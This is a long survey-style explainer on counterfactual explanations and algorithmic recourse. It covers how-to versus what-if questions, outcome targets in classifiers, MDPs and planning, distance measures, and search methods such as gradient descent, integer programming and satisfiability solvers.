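# Counterfactual explanations that derive actions from a desired outcome

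## Background: asking how to reach an outcome

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for a system or process to give another result. The usual example is a loan applicant rejected by a bank's software. She may want to know why she was refused, what would happen if she saved more, and how she can get approved. A counterfactual explanation answers the last question. For example, the same software would have approved her if her income had been £14,000 higher. She specifies the outcome, and a search finds changes that would produce it. Researchers have since extended the idea from single decisions to sequences of decisions, such as a course of treatment or a delivery round, where the outcome might be a patient's recovery or goods reaching the right shop.

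Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the idea its current form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Writing about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, they argued that a person can get a useful explanation of an automated decision without being told how the software works internally. For example, it is enough for a loan applicant to know that the bank refused at an income of £30,000 and would have made an offer at £45,000. Programs that search for such changes are a little older. The earliest one covered in *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) dates from 2014.

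### Why not, what if and how to

Suppose the applicant earns £30,000 a year, has £2,000 in savings and owes £8,000, and the bank uses a simple rule. Counting in thousands of pounds, it adds her income to twice her savings, subtracts her debt, and approves her if the result is at least 40. Her score is 30 + 4 − 8 = 26, which is 14 short.

The bank's rule is a classifier, a function that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, here "approve" and "refuse". Income, savings and debt are its features, the measured properties that describe a case. Banks usually fit real credit models to past data instead of writing them by hand, and these models have more features, but she would ask the same questions.

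When she asks why the bank refused her, she almost certainly has an alternative in mind. Karimi and colleagues, drawing on a review of the social science on explanation, note that people who ask "why P?" usually mean "why P rather than Q?" and leave Q unspoken. Q, the alternative they contrast with what happened, is called the foil. Once she states it, she has a why-not question (why did the bank not approve me?), and the answer is a reason, such as the 8 points she loses because of her debt.

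With a what-if question, by contrast, she has to supply a change herself. If she saved £3,000 more, her score would be 30 + 10 − 8 = 32, and the bank would still refuse. If she saved £7,000 more, she would reach 40 and get the loan. With a how-to question, she supplies the outcome "approved" and gets back a change that would achieve it, such as £14,000 more income, £7,000 more savings, or £3,000 more savings and no debt.

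| Question | What she supplies | What she gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the bank not approve me? | The decision and a foil | Reasons for the difference |
| What if I saved £3,000 more? | A change | The decision that would follow |
| How can I get approved? | A target outcome | One or more changes, or none |

People who design explanations for software users sort questions in much the same way. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) compiled a bank of questions that users ask AI systems and used it in interviews with 20 design practitioners at IBM. They took "why", "why not" and "what if" from earlier work on users' questions about other kinds of software, and added "how to be that", which asks for the change (often the smallest one) that would give a particular different prediction. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, Liao and Varshney (2021) matched counterfactual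 explanations to "how to be that", and plots of how the prediction changes as a single feature varies to "what if". *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) has a similar category, "how-to explanations", which covers changes to the model as well as to the input.

Not everyone distinguishes between the terms. *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (Ferrario and Loi, 2020) describes a counterfactual explanation as a "what-if" scenario, and "With £14,000 more income you would have got the loan" does read like the answer to a what-if question. But someone asking a what-if question chooses the £14,000 themselves, whereas a counterfactual explanation derives it from the desired outcome.

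### Running the question backwards

Let f(a) be the bank's decision after the applicant makes some change a. Answering a what-if question means computing f(a) for a given a. Answering a how-to question means finding an a such that f(a) = y*, where y* is the wanted outcome. How-to is therefore the inverse of what-if, and as is common with inverses, the answer may not be unique, because under a fixed rule each change leads to exactly one decision, but any number of changes can lead to the same decision.

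In the example, let i be extra income, s extra savings and d the debt she repays, all in thousands of pounds. She gets the loan whenever i + 2s + d is at least 14, with d no more than 8. Infinitely many combinations satisfy this. But suppose her employer has frozen her pay and she can save only £2,000 after repaying the whole debt. The most she can gain is then 8 + 4 = 12 points, short of the 14 she needs, so the how-to question has no answer.

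Database researchers also distinguish what-if questions from how-to questions. *HypeR* (Galhotra, Gilad and colleagues, 2022) presents a query system for both and illustrates it with Amazon product data. An analyst can ask what a 10% price rise on Asus laptops would do to their average rating, or how to change laptop prices to get the highest average rating for laptops and cameras, provided each price stays between $500 and $800 and within $100 of its current value. The system treats the how-to query as an optimisation over all the what-if queries that respect those limits. Nearly every how-to method similarly combines a way to answer what-if questions with a way to avoid evaluating every one.

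Of the many available answers, Wachter and colleagues favour the "closest possible world", the one that differs least from the actual case. They concede that several varied answers may help more than the nearest one, since it may require a change the person cannot make.

It is also useful for an applicant to know when no change they could make would lead to approval. Asking what-if questions is a poor way to find this out, because even after a hundred refusals, an untried change might still work. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) treats the search as an optimisation problem for classifiers that, like the bank's rule, add up weighted features. If the problem has no solution, that proves the applicant cannot get approval from the model. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) extends the test from individuals to whole regions of cases, so that developers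 can find people who have no way to get approved before a model goes into use.

### From a profile to something one can do

Algorithmic recourse means the actions a person can take to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one, though some authors use the term for the person's ability to do so. It overlaps with counterfactual explanation, but Karimi and colleagues distinguish the two. In their loan example, an explanation describes the profile that would have led to the loan, while a recommendation describes the actions that would have led the applicant to that profile.

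*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) gives an example of a wide gap between a true counterfactual and useful advice. A student gets 5 out of 10 on a multiple-choice calculus exam and fails. She would have scored 7 and passed if she had answered A to question 3 and B to question 6, but knowing this is useless to her when she sits a new paper the following week. She needs to be told to revise derivatives and integrals.

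Getting from profiles to actions requires a model of what causes what. The standard choice is a structural causal model (SCM), a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes and a noise term, which represents everything the model leaves out. Beretta gives the example of a drug that patients receive or don't receive based on a coin toss. 90% of patients will be in good health if they get the drug and poor health if they don't, and for the other 10% the reverse is true. The noise term determines which group a patient belongs to.

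An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and lets the effects pass to the variables it causes. Giving everyone the drug, written do(T = 1), replaces the coin toss with a constant and leaves the equation for health unchanged. In this model 90% of patients would then be well, against 10% if nobody got the drug. Suppose a patient had the drug and is in poor health. He must be among the 10% who do badly on the drug, and they would have been well without it. The drug was therefore the wrong choice for him, although it is the right one on average. Reaching this conclusion requires holding his noise term at its actual value, which makes it a counterfactual about him rather than a forecast about patients in general.

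A pay rise would probably increase the loan applicant's savings, so a rise of less than £14,000 might be enough.

### Decisions that follow one another

For processes that unfold over time, most of the research uses one of two models. One is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. For example, a doctor sees a patient once a week for three weeks. The patient's state is either "ill" or "well". While he is ill, the doctor can give a low dose, which has a 30% chance of making him well by the following week, or a high dose, which has a 60% chance. Once well, he needs no treatment and stays well. Each week he is well earns a reward of 1.

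A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. This doctor's policy is to give a low dose whenever the patient is ill and nothing otherwise. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. Here, the patient is ill and gets a low dose in each of the first two weeks, then is well and gets nothing in the third. The return is the total reward over the run, in this case 1. Often the return discounts later rewards. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) defines it as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the patient's one good week, the third, counts for 0.81.

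A how-to question about this patient might ask which doses would have given a return of 2. A high dose in the first week could have done it, if it had worked. We can't tell from the 60% figure whether it would have worked for him, because that figure describes ill patients in general, and this patient then failed to respond to a low dose. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) deals with this by writing the MDP's transitions as an SCM, so that what actually happened gives information about the noise.

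The other model, the planning problem, leaves out chance. It has an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which hold afterwards. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (Gigante, Leofante and Micheli, 2025) uses the example of a delivery firm. Meat, coffee and a truck are at a depot, and the goal is to have the meat at a butchery and the coffee at a coffee shop. Loading an item requires the item and the truck to be in the same place, and its effect is that the item is in the truck. Driving requires a road and a driver at the truck's location. If the driver starts at the depot, a six-action plan reaches the goal: load the meat, load the coffee, drive to the butchery, unload the meat, drive to the coffee shop, unload the coffee. If the driver starts at the coffee shop, no plan exists because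 he has no way to reach the truck.

### Feature changes, actions and policies

The answers to how-to questions come in three kinds. The simplest is a set of feature changes, such as an income of £44,000 instead of £30,000. The applicant learns the bank's threshold but not how to reach it. She can check the answer against the bank's rule without knowing how people come to earn more. Beretta compares this kind of answer to telling a mountaineer which refuge is nearest in a straight line. Someone with a topographic map would look for the quickest route, which might well lead to a different refuge.

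The route to a desired outcome can be a single action or a sequence of actions. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds*, point out that a list of feature differences suggests a person can make all the changes at once, when realistic advice might be to pay down debt first and then raise income. They model a loan applicant's progress as a Markov decision process (MDP) whose states are her features, because an action's result can differ slightly from what she intended. For example, someone who aims to earn $1,000 more may end up with $990. Belle (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans*, uses nearly the same loan example in planning, where the task is to turn a plan that ends in refusal into a similar plan that ends in approval. Given a past trajectory, Tsirtsis and colleagues search for a better sequence that differs from the observed one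 in at most k actions, which shows a doctor the few decisions that might have mattered.

A policy gives an action for every state the process might reach, whereas a fixed sequence gives no guidance once events depart from it, such as when the high dose fails in the first week. "High dose whenever the patient is ill" is a policy, and the doctor can follow it whatever happens in that week. Kobialka, Gerlach and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes*, look for the smallest change to an existing policy that makes a desirable outcome likely enough. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) starts from an observed trajectory and a target return. The answer is the policy with the fewest changes of action among those whose expected return meets the target under every model considered.

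Policies are also much harder to read. If the loan applicant's three features could each take ten values, a complete policy for her would have a thousand entries, most of them for situations she will never be in.

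## Specifying an outcome instead of an action

### When the user names the action

Many tools that explain plans or learned behaviour start from an action the user names. The user picks something the system did, suggests an alternative, and sees where it would have led. People seem to ask for such comparisons unprompted. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people three plans and collected 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions and only 5 were "how" questions. About 90% compared what the plan did with a particular alternative. But a finished plan already reaches its goal, so these participants had little reason to ask how to reach it, whereas someone who has been refused a loan has good reason to ask how to get one.

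Krarup and colleagues turn each question into a constraint. The planner solves the original problem again with the constraint added, and the user compares the two plans. In their warehouse example, two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move two pallets to new shelves. A robot has to set up a shelf before anything can go on it, and it cannot do this while carrying a pallet. The best plan takes 20.003 time units. Early in this plan, Tom reaches a shelf where one of the pallets is waiting. A user might well ask why Tom then sets up the shelf instead of picking up the pallet.

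To answer a question of the form "why action a rather than action b in state s?", the method keeps the plan up to s, inserts b, and replans from the resulting state. In this case no plan reaches the goal. Jerry is already carrying the other pallet, so if Tom picks one up too, neither robot can set up a shelf or unload. This is a good answer, and the user had to supply only one action rather than a whole alternative plan.

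The answer depends heavily on exactly what the user suggests. In *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, Cashmore, Collins and colleagues (2019), who built an earlier version of the framework, asked the same thing about Tom's next action, driving away once the shelf is ready. This time there is a plan, which takes 23.504 units, but in it Tom picks up the pallet and immediately puts it back. If the user asks only that Tom load the pallet at some point, Krarup and colleagues' planner finds a plan of 23.502 units in which Tom delivers it.

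Suggestions can also lead to better plans by luck. Krarup and colleagues generated questions at random for harder problems, where a planner often fails to find the best plan, and one question led to a plan 85 units shorter than the original 256. A user who wants a shorter plan would do better to ask for one directly.

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, use a grid in which the agent has to reach a goal while avoiding traps, a monster and a forest. A user might ask why it goes up and then right instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. The method builds a policy for the second route by computing

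Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a).

Here Q_t is the expected return from taking action a in state s, and Q_I is a bonus for the actions the user named, which shrinks with distance from the current state. The program then simulates both policies and reports the consequences that only one of them has, such as ending up in a trap. The bonus favors the user's route but doesn't force the agent to follow it, so the agent can still leave the route where another action scores higher. In a pilot survey of 82 people, participants tended to prefer explanations of the whole policy to explanations of the next action.

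In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) present COViz, a tool that makes a simulated car take a different action, lets it drive under its own policy for seven steps, and shows the two futures side by side. COViz uses the agent's second-best action by default, and they leave user-chosen actions to future work. *TalkToAgent* (2025) lets users hold an alternative action for a period, describe a different way of behaving, or propose another policy.

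A user who supplies the action must already suspect which action matters. A run of ten steps with four possible actions at each has 30 single-action changes and over a million possible sequences. The difficulty arises even in the doctor's three-week treatment. If he gives low doses throughout, the patient is well in week 2 with probability 0.3 and in week 3 with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, so the expected return is 0.81 good weeks. A user who asks about a high dose in week 2 learns that it would raise the expected return to 1.02, but would have to ask about week 1 to learn that a high dose then would raise it to 1.32.

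For cases where users don't state the foil, *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) considers asking for it or predicting it, and proposes telling users whatever is most likely to surprise them. Winikoff's *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) deals with programs built around beliefs, desires and intentions. Its explanations cover every valid alternative and keep any reason that bears on at least one of them. Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred contrastive answers, but no clear benefit from giving explanations at all. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022), users often preferred complete explanations to contrastive ones, and the complete ones were never worse, at least when they were reasonably short.

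Sometimes the desired outcome is itself an action, and the program searches for a state that would have led to it. Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, describe a robot that runs memory exercises and ends one after a wrong answer. A caregiver asks why it did not repeat the sequence. The program looks for a state in which the robot would have repeated it, and finds that the user's frustration level would have had to be 0.7 or lower instead of 0.8. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, defines counterfactual explanation in this narrower sense, with the changes made to the agent's input. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead describes a search for actions or policies that would lead to better outcomes, which requires a definition of "better".

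### The forms a target can take

A program can only search for an outcome that it can check. Most targets take one of five forms.

| Target | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A class | f(x′) = y* | The bank's decision is "approve" |
| A score at or above a threshold | s(x′) ≥ τ | The applicant scores at least 40 |
| An expected return at or above a value | E_π[G] ≥ R* | The patient averages at least 1.3 good weeks |
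| A limit on the probability of a bad state | P_π(reach B) ≤ β | The risk of a severe reaction is at most 4% |
| A temporal-logic condition | ρ ⊨ φ | The meat arrives before the coffee |

In the first two rows, x′ is the changed case, f the classifier and s the score. In the next two rows, π is the policy, G the return and B the set of bad states. In the last row, ρ is a run, φ is a formula, and ⊨ means "satisfies".

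For the loan applicant, the first two targets are equivalent because the bank approves at 40. But if she knows the score, she can set a higher target to leave a margin. A target of 45 requires 19 more points instead of 14, and she would then still qualify if her income fell by £5,000. With more than two classes, she also has to say which one she wants. If the bank could refer applications to a member of staff, "not refused" would be a different target from "approved" and would never be harder to reach.

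Temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, so that a formula can describe a whole run and not just its end. The delivery firm's six-action plan satisfies one such formula, "No coffee delivery until the meat delivery". Belle uses conditions on the state at the end of a sequence of actions. In one example, the goal is for an object to be unbroken after someone picks it up and drops it, and the explanation is a different sequence of actions that leaves it broken. If someone could mend the object, "unbroken at the end" and "never broken" would be different targets, since breaking and then mending it would satisfy only the first.

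### How the form changes the answer

Suppose the applicant's pay can only rise in steps of £5,000. Three steps take her score from 26 to 41, which meets a target of at least 40 but not one of exactly 40. With the exact target, someone who already scores 44 would be advised to earn £4,000 less. Bank applicants don't want that advice, but an exact target is useful to a developer who wants to see what a given level of performance looks like, even if it is worse than the current one.

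*BXRL* (2026) describes a method that searches for a policy minimising |J − R*|, where J is the policy's expected return and R* is the target, plus a penalty for departing from the original policy. The method penalises overshooting the target as much as falling short. Another measure of behaviour, with its own target, can replace the return. The minimisation always produces a policy, even if the target is out of reach or the penalty is so heavy that the search stops early, so the user has to check whether the result meets the target. If the target were a constraint, a policy that missed it would not be a valid solution.

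The doctor's options show that much else depends on the form. Suppose each high dose has a 4% risk of causing a severe reaction, whether or not the dose works, and that a reaction does not affect recovery. The doctor gives the second dose only if the patient is still ill.

| Doses in weeks 1 and 2 | Expected good weeks | Well by week 3 | Severe reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 0.81 | 51% | 0% |
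| Low, high | 1.02 | 72% | 2.8% |
| High, low | 1.32 | 72% | 4% |
| High, high | 1.44 | 84% | 5.5% |

If the doctor currently gives low doses and the target is an average of 1.3 good weeks, the smallest change that meets it is a high dose in week 1. If the target is instead a 70% chance of being well by week 3, a high dose in either week is enough, because this target doesn't depend on how early the patient recovers.

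If the only target is to keep the risk of a reaction to 4%, the low doses already meet it, so the answer is to change nothing. Leaving the patient untreated would meet it too. Doing very little often satisfies targets that only rule out failure. Adding a target for success fixes this, but there may then be no solution. The doctor can keep the risk to 4% or get the chance of recovery to 80%, but no policy does both, even one that chooses doses at random.

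It also matters whether the target concerns one run or all of them. A high dose that works straight away gives the patient two good weeks, but no policy gives two on average, because the best average is 1.44. No policy can guarantee recovery by week 3 either. The same choice arises in planning without chance, where a user can ask for one plan that satisfies a condition or for every plan that reaches the goal to satisfy it, which is usually a much stronger demand.

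### Who sets the target

The applicant can only choose a target that the bank's model can output, such as "approve". She can't ask for a home she can afford, or for a life in which she doesn't need the loan. Similarly, the patient's return counts good weeks because someone defined the reward that way, but he may care more about side effects.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, calls recourse a major advance over approaches driven only by goals or utility, but objects that it "usually begins once the target has already been fixed". When people make big decisions, such as what to study or what work to do, they are often still finding out what they want, and the experience may change what they value. Ji's example is a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make the qualification valuable, while AI is also reorganising the entry-level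 jobs that the qualification used to lead to. Correct advice on how to get admitted could still leave her worse off. Ji thinks the danger is greatest for people with little money or guidance, who are least able to recover from a wrong choice. Ji asks institutions to keep alternatives visible before people commit themselves and to offer second chances when a recommended path fails.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe two earlier defences of recourse that contain a reply. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) argue that people can plan their lives only if they understand how society makes decisions and can get unfavourable ones changed, since one goal is often a means to many others. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022) argue that recourse gives people real options if the recommendations are feasible and varied enough to suit different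 lives. On either view, someone can use the bank's target for her own purposes without sharing the bank's idea of what is good for her.

This reply seems right for most loans. The applicant usually knows what she wants the money for, and refusing to tell her how to get it would not make her freer. The reply is weaker for degrees and careers, where she needs to think about the target itself. Huang and Grote also note that institutions can use recommendations to steer people's finances or education. Offering more routes doesn't help much against such steering, because they all lead to the same outcome.

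### Changing the next decision or contesting the last one

The applicant may also think the refusal was wrong. Huang and Grote argue that recourse is then a poor substitute for contestability, which they define as information that gives her grounds to demand that the decision be revoked. Recourse assumes that both sides are cooperating over a future decision, whereas contesting concerns a past decision in which the institution may prefer that she not find the error.

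In one example, Kenji would have got a job if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. A search for the smallest feasible change returns the first fact, so the advice he gets is to work for another year. The second fact gives him grounds for a complaint, but a search restricted to things he can change will never return it. Recourse tends to leave out the features that matter for contesting a decision, such as race, sex and age.

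Huang and Grote contrast this with the view of Wachter and colleagues, who expected counterfactuals to help people contest decisions by revealing which factors counted. Sometimes they would, as another of Huang and Grote's examples shows. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt relative to her income. If the bank tells her that it would have approved her with a ratio below some figure, and she knows hers is already below it, she has found the mistake, but an explanation about her savings wouldn't reveal it. Nothing ensures that she gets the useful explanation, and a bank that chooses among true explanations can choose one that protects itself.

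Huang and Grote's remedy is to let people repeatedly test their own what-if changes on the model, with help from a case worker. This brings back the difficulty of knowing which changes to ask about. They discuss Kyle Behm, a real applicant whose personality test results counted against him for low-skill service jobs. He knew he had bipolar disorder but may not have realised it was relevant to the test. A case worker could have suggested asking about it. The number of questions would also need a limit, because enough answers can let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information.

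An outcome-driven search could do part of this work if it ran with the opposite restriction, holding everything fixed except the features that the employer may not use. Huang and Grote worry that the number of combinations grows exponentially, since a model might favour white men without favouring white people or men in general. Three yes-or-no features, though, give only seven combinations to try. A more serious limit is that the search finds nothing if the model never receives race as an input, even where postcode acts as a proxy for it. The search wouldn't help Aisha either. For errors like hers, Huang and Grote recommend that the bank show applicants their records and ask whether they are correct.

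## Finding feature changes that reach a target prediction

A loan applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The bank adds her salary to five times her balance and approves her if the total is at least $225,000. Her total is $200,000, so she is $25,000 short. She would get the loan with $25,000 more salary, or with only $5,000 more in the bank, because each dollar there counts five times. A combination would also work, such as $10,000 more salary and $3,000 more balance. This example assumes for now that a pay rise has no effect on her savings.

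### Two ways to write the problem

The direct version asks for the smallest change that works:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y*.

The classifier is f, the applicant's current features are x, the changed features are x′, and the target outcome is y*. The distance d measures how far x′ is from x.

Wachter and colleagues instead fold the target into the quantity they minimise:

minimise λ(f(x′) − y*)² + d(x, x′).

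In this version, f(x′) must be a number, such as a score or a predicted probability, and y* is the target number. The first term, the prediction loss, grows as the prediction moves away from the target, and the second grows as x′ moves away from x. The positive weight λ sets how much extra change is worth accepting to get closer to the target.

Suppose the applicant changes only her balance, by b thousand dollars, and the distance is b. The method then minimises λ(25 − 5b)² + b. If λ is 0.004 or less, the best choice is to change nothing. At λ = 0.01 she adds $3,000, which brings her total to $215,000. At 0.1 she adds $4,800, for a total of $224,000, and at 1 she adds $4,980, for a total of $224,900. For any λ above 0.004, her total is 1/(10λ) thousand dollars short, so no value of λ gets her the loan. Wachter and colleagues raise λ and solve again until the prediction is close enough to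 the target. That works for a predicted exam grade, but a bank with a strict threshold refuses anyone below it, so the program has to aim slightly above the threshold.

Very large weights also make the search unstable. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, compares the resulting objective to a deep, narrow valley along the decision boundary. An algorithm moving downhill tends to bounce between the steep sides and makes little progress along the floor. Russell therefore keeps the target as a constraint.

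Another remedy is to change the loss. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, point out that a squared loss leads to bigger changes than people need, because it keeps pulling the predicted probability towards 1 when anything above the threshold (typically 0.5) would do. Their method, DiCE, uses a hinge loss, which is zero once the prediction passes the threshold by a fixed margin. For the applicant, a hinge loss without the margin would be 25 − 5b until b reaches 5 and zero after that. Any λ above 0.2 then gives exactly $5,000.

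### Which change counts as nearest

Neither version specifies how to measure distance, and the answer depends on that choice. The last row of the table is based on an assumed median absolute deviation (MAD) of $20,000 for salaries and $2,000 for balances among the bank's customers. The MAD measures spread as the median of how far each customer's value is from the median value.

| Distance | Nearest change for the applicant |
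|---|---|
| Total dollars | $5,000 more balance |
| Total percentage change | $5,000 more balance (20%, against 33% for salary) |
| Number of features changed | A tie between salary and balance |
| Straight-line distance in dollars | $962 more salary and $4,808 more balance |
| Largest single change in dollars | $4,167 more of each |
| Total change, each feature divided by its MAD | $25,000 more salary |

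The $5,000 change in balance is smaller than the $25,000 rise in salary in both dollars and percentages. Dividing each change by its feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) makes the salary change the smaller one, because a $5,000 difference in balance is unusual among these customers and a $25,000 difference in salary is not. Counting the changed features rates the two options equally, and it would rate a $25,000 rise and a $1 million rise equally too, so this method needs a second criterion to break ties.

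Minimizing the straight-line distance spreads the change over both features, but changing the balance alone is only 2% further. Most people would surely accept the extra 2% to change one thing instead of two. Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023) note in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* that sparsity and closeness often conflict in this way, and that methods seldom justify how they trade one off against the other.

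Wachter and colleagues tried several distances on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), their law school entrance exam score and their race. The network predicted a below-average grade for one white student with a GPA of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, and they asked what would have produced an average prediction. Plain squared distance gave a GPA of 8.4, above the usual maximum of 4, and an exam score of 20.6. This distance counts one GPA point the same as one exam point, although exam scores vary far more. Adjusting for each feature's spread gave a GPA of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. The MAD-weighted total gave an exam score of 34.9 and left the GPA unchanged. They recommend trying the MAD-weighted total first, because it tends to leave most features alone and a few extreme cases don't distort it.

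The choice of distance can also determine whether a counterfactual is usable. In *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019) searched for the nearest counterfactuals for the predictions of a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. On one dataset, the nearest counterfactual changed the person's age in 13% of cases when the distance counted the changed features, 20% when it added up the sizes of the changes, and 84% when it took the largest change. Some counterfactuals required people to become younger. Forbidding changes to age solves this, but it doubled the average distance under the second measure for the people affected.

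None of these distances measures effort. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* comes a little closer by using percentiles. One of its cost functions is the largest number of percentiles that any feature must move. Another gives more weight to steps near the top, so that moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income counts for over six times as much as moving from the 50th to the 55th. But the paper still treats all features as equally hard to change unless an expert supplies other weights.

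### Gradient descent

Wachter and colleagues adapt the method that trains a neural network by adjusting its weights to reduce errors, but they keep the weights fixed and adjust the input data instead. The program starts from a random x′ and calculates the gradient, which is how fast the objective changes with each feature. It then changes every feature slightly in the direction that lowers the objective, and repeats until the objective stops falling. If the prediction is still too far from the target, the program raises λ and continues. The researchers use Adam, a standard version of gradient descent, and say that any algorithm able to train the network seems to work equally well.

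For a linear score, such as the bank's, the objective is convex, so going downhill leads to its lowest point. A neural network's objective usually has many local minima, and the program may settle in a poor one. Wachter and colleagues therefore run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result.

You can easily check whether an answer is valid by running the classifier on it. But the method doesn't guarantee that the answer is the nearest one, or that it will find an answer when one exists. DiCE, which also uses gradient descent, stops after at most 5,000 steps. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports that all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid on two credit datasets, but on hospital triage data the share ranged from 99% down to 68% across five settings. So if the search fails for a rejected applicant, a change that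 would get them approved may still exist.

Gradient descent also treats every feature as a continuous quantity. The law students' data records race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then took the nearer answer. For Black students, this answer changed their race to white, which showed that the prediction depended on race. This method doesn't scale well, since ten yes-or-no features would need 1,024 runs.

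Finally, the method needs gradients. Decision trees don't provide useful ones, because their output is flat almost everywhere and jumps at thresholds. A model that only returns decisions doesn't provide them either, so whoever computes the explanation this way needs access to the model's internals.

### Integer programming over allowed actions

For linear classifiers, *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* replaces the downhill search with an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The method first lists the possible changes to each feature. Say the applicant can raise her salary by $5,000, $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000, and her balance by $2,000, $4,000, $6,000, $8,000 or $10,000. Each entry gets a variable that is 1 if she makes that change and 0 otherwise, and each feature also gets a variable for "no change". The constraints require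 exactly one choice per feature and a total gain in score of at least $25,000. The program minimises the total cost of the chosen entries.

A general-purpose solver then searches for the lowest-cost change. It first lets the variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives a lower limit on the cost. It then splits the problem in two by setting one fractional variable to 0 in one branch and 1 in the other, and repeats. If a branch's lower limit is above the cost of a solution already found, the solver drops that branch. It ends with either the lowest-cost answer or a proof that no answer exists. For the applicant, that answer is raising the balance by $6,000 if cost means total dollars. In the credit-scoring experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second per person.

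Because the program calculates every cost in advance, the cost function can have almost any shape. Further constraints, such as allowing education only to increase, are easy to add. However, the guarantee covers only the changes on the list. If the applicant couldn't add to her balance, a $25,000 pay rise would still get her the loan, but the solver would report that she has no way to get it because the list stops at $20,000. The paper therefore recommends loose limits, so that drastic changes appear as answers with very high costs.

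Russell extends integer programming to features that mix numbers and categories. In one credit dataset, the months since a person's last missed payment can be a number or one of several codes, such as −7 for people with no missed payments. Changing 7 to 8 adds a month, but changing −7 to −8 switches to a code with a different meaning. Modellers often give each code its own yes-or-no variable. Without further constraints, a search can then switch on several codes at once and describe a person who could not exist. Russell's constraints make exactly one option true, either one of the codes or "has an ordinary number", so every solution translates back into a possible record. *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (2024) still builds on this formulation.

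### Logic solvers for trees and mixed data

Many lenders don't use linear models. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022) focuses on ensembles of decision trees because they perform best on tabular data and are widely used in finance. Karimi and colleagues' method, MACE, can search such models exactly by translating them into logical formulas.

MACE first converts the classifier into a formula. Each leaf of a decision tree becomes a statement such as "income is above 50 and debt is below 10 and the decision is approve". In a common kind of neural network, each neuron outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, which is also easy to write as an either-or statement. MACE then adds formulas for the target, for any restrictions (such as "age stays the same") and for "the distance is at most δ". A satisfiability solver, a program that software engineers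 use to verify code, either finds values that make all the formulas true or proves that none exist.

MACE varies δ to find the nearest counterfactual. Suppose salaries at the applicant's bank span $100,000 and balances span $50,000, and distance is the average change in the two features, each as a share of its range. The nearest counterfactual, a balance $5,000 higher, is then at a distance of 0.05. MACE first checks for a counterfactual within 0.5, then 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, and the solver finds one each time. At 0.031 and 0.047, the solver proves there is none, and at 0.055 it finds one. After these seven checks, MACE has a counterfactual within 0.055 and a proof that none lies within 0.047. Each further check halves the gap, so about 17 checks in total are enough to find the distance to within 0.00001.

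This method works for any model and distance that a simple program can express, and it always finds a counterfactual if one exists, but it can be slow. On the three datasets tested, it took seconds per person for linear models and up to about two minutes for random forests. For a tiny neural network with two hidden layers of ten neurons, it took more than twelve hours on average in the slowest setting. Faster solvers would reduce these times.

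### Offering several answers

The program usually lacks information about which changes would suit a particular person. Laugel and colleagues see this as the main reason to offer several answers and let the person choose. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the different local minima gradient descent reaches can provide some variety, but Russell points out that this fails for linear classifiers, which have only one minimum.

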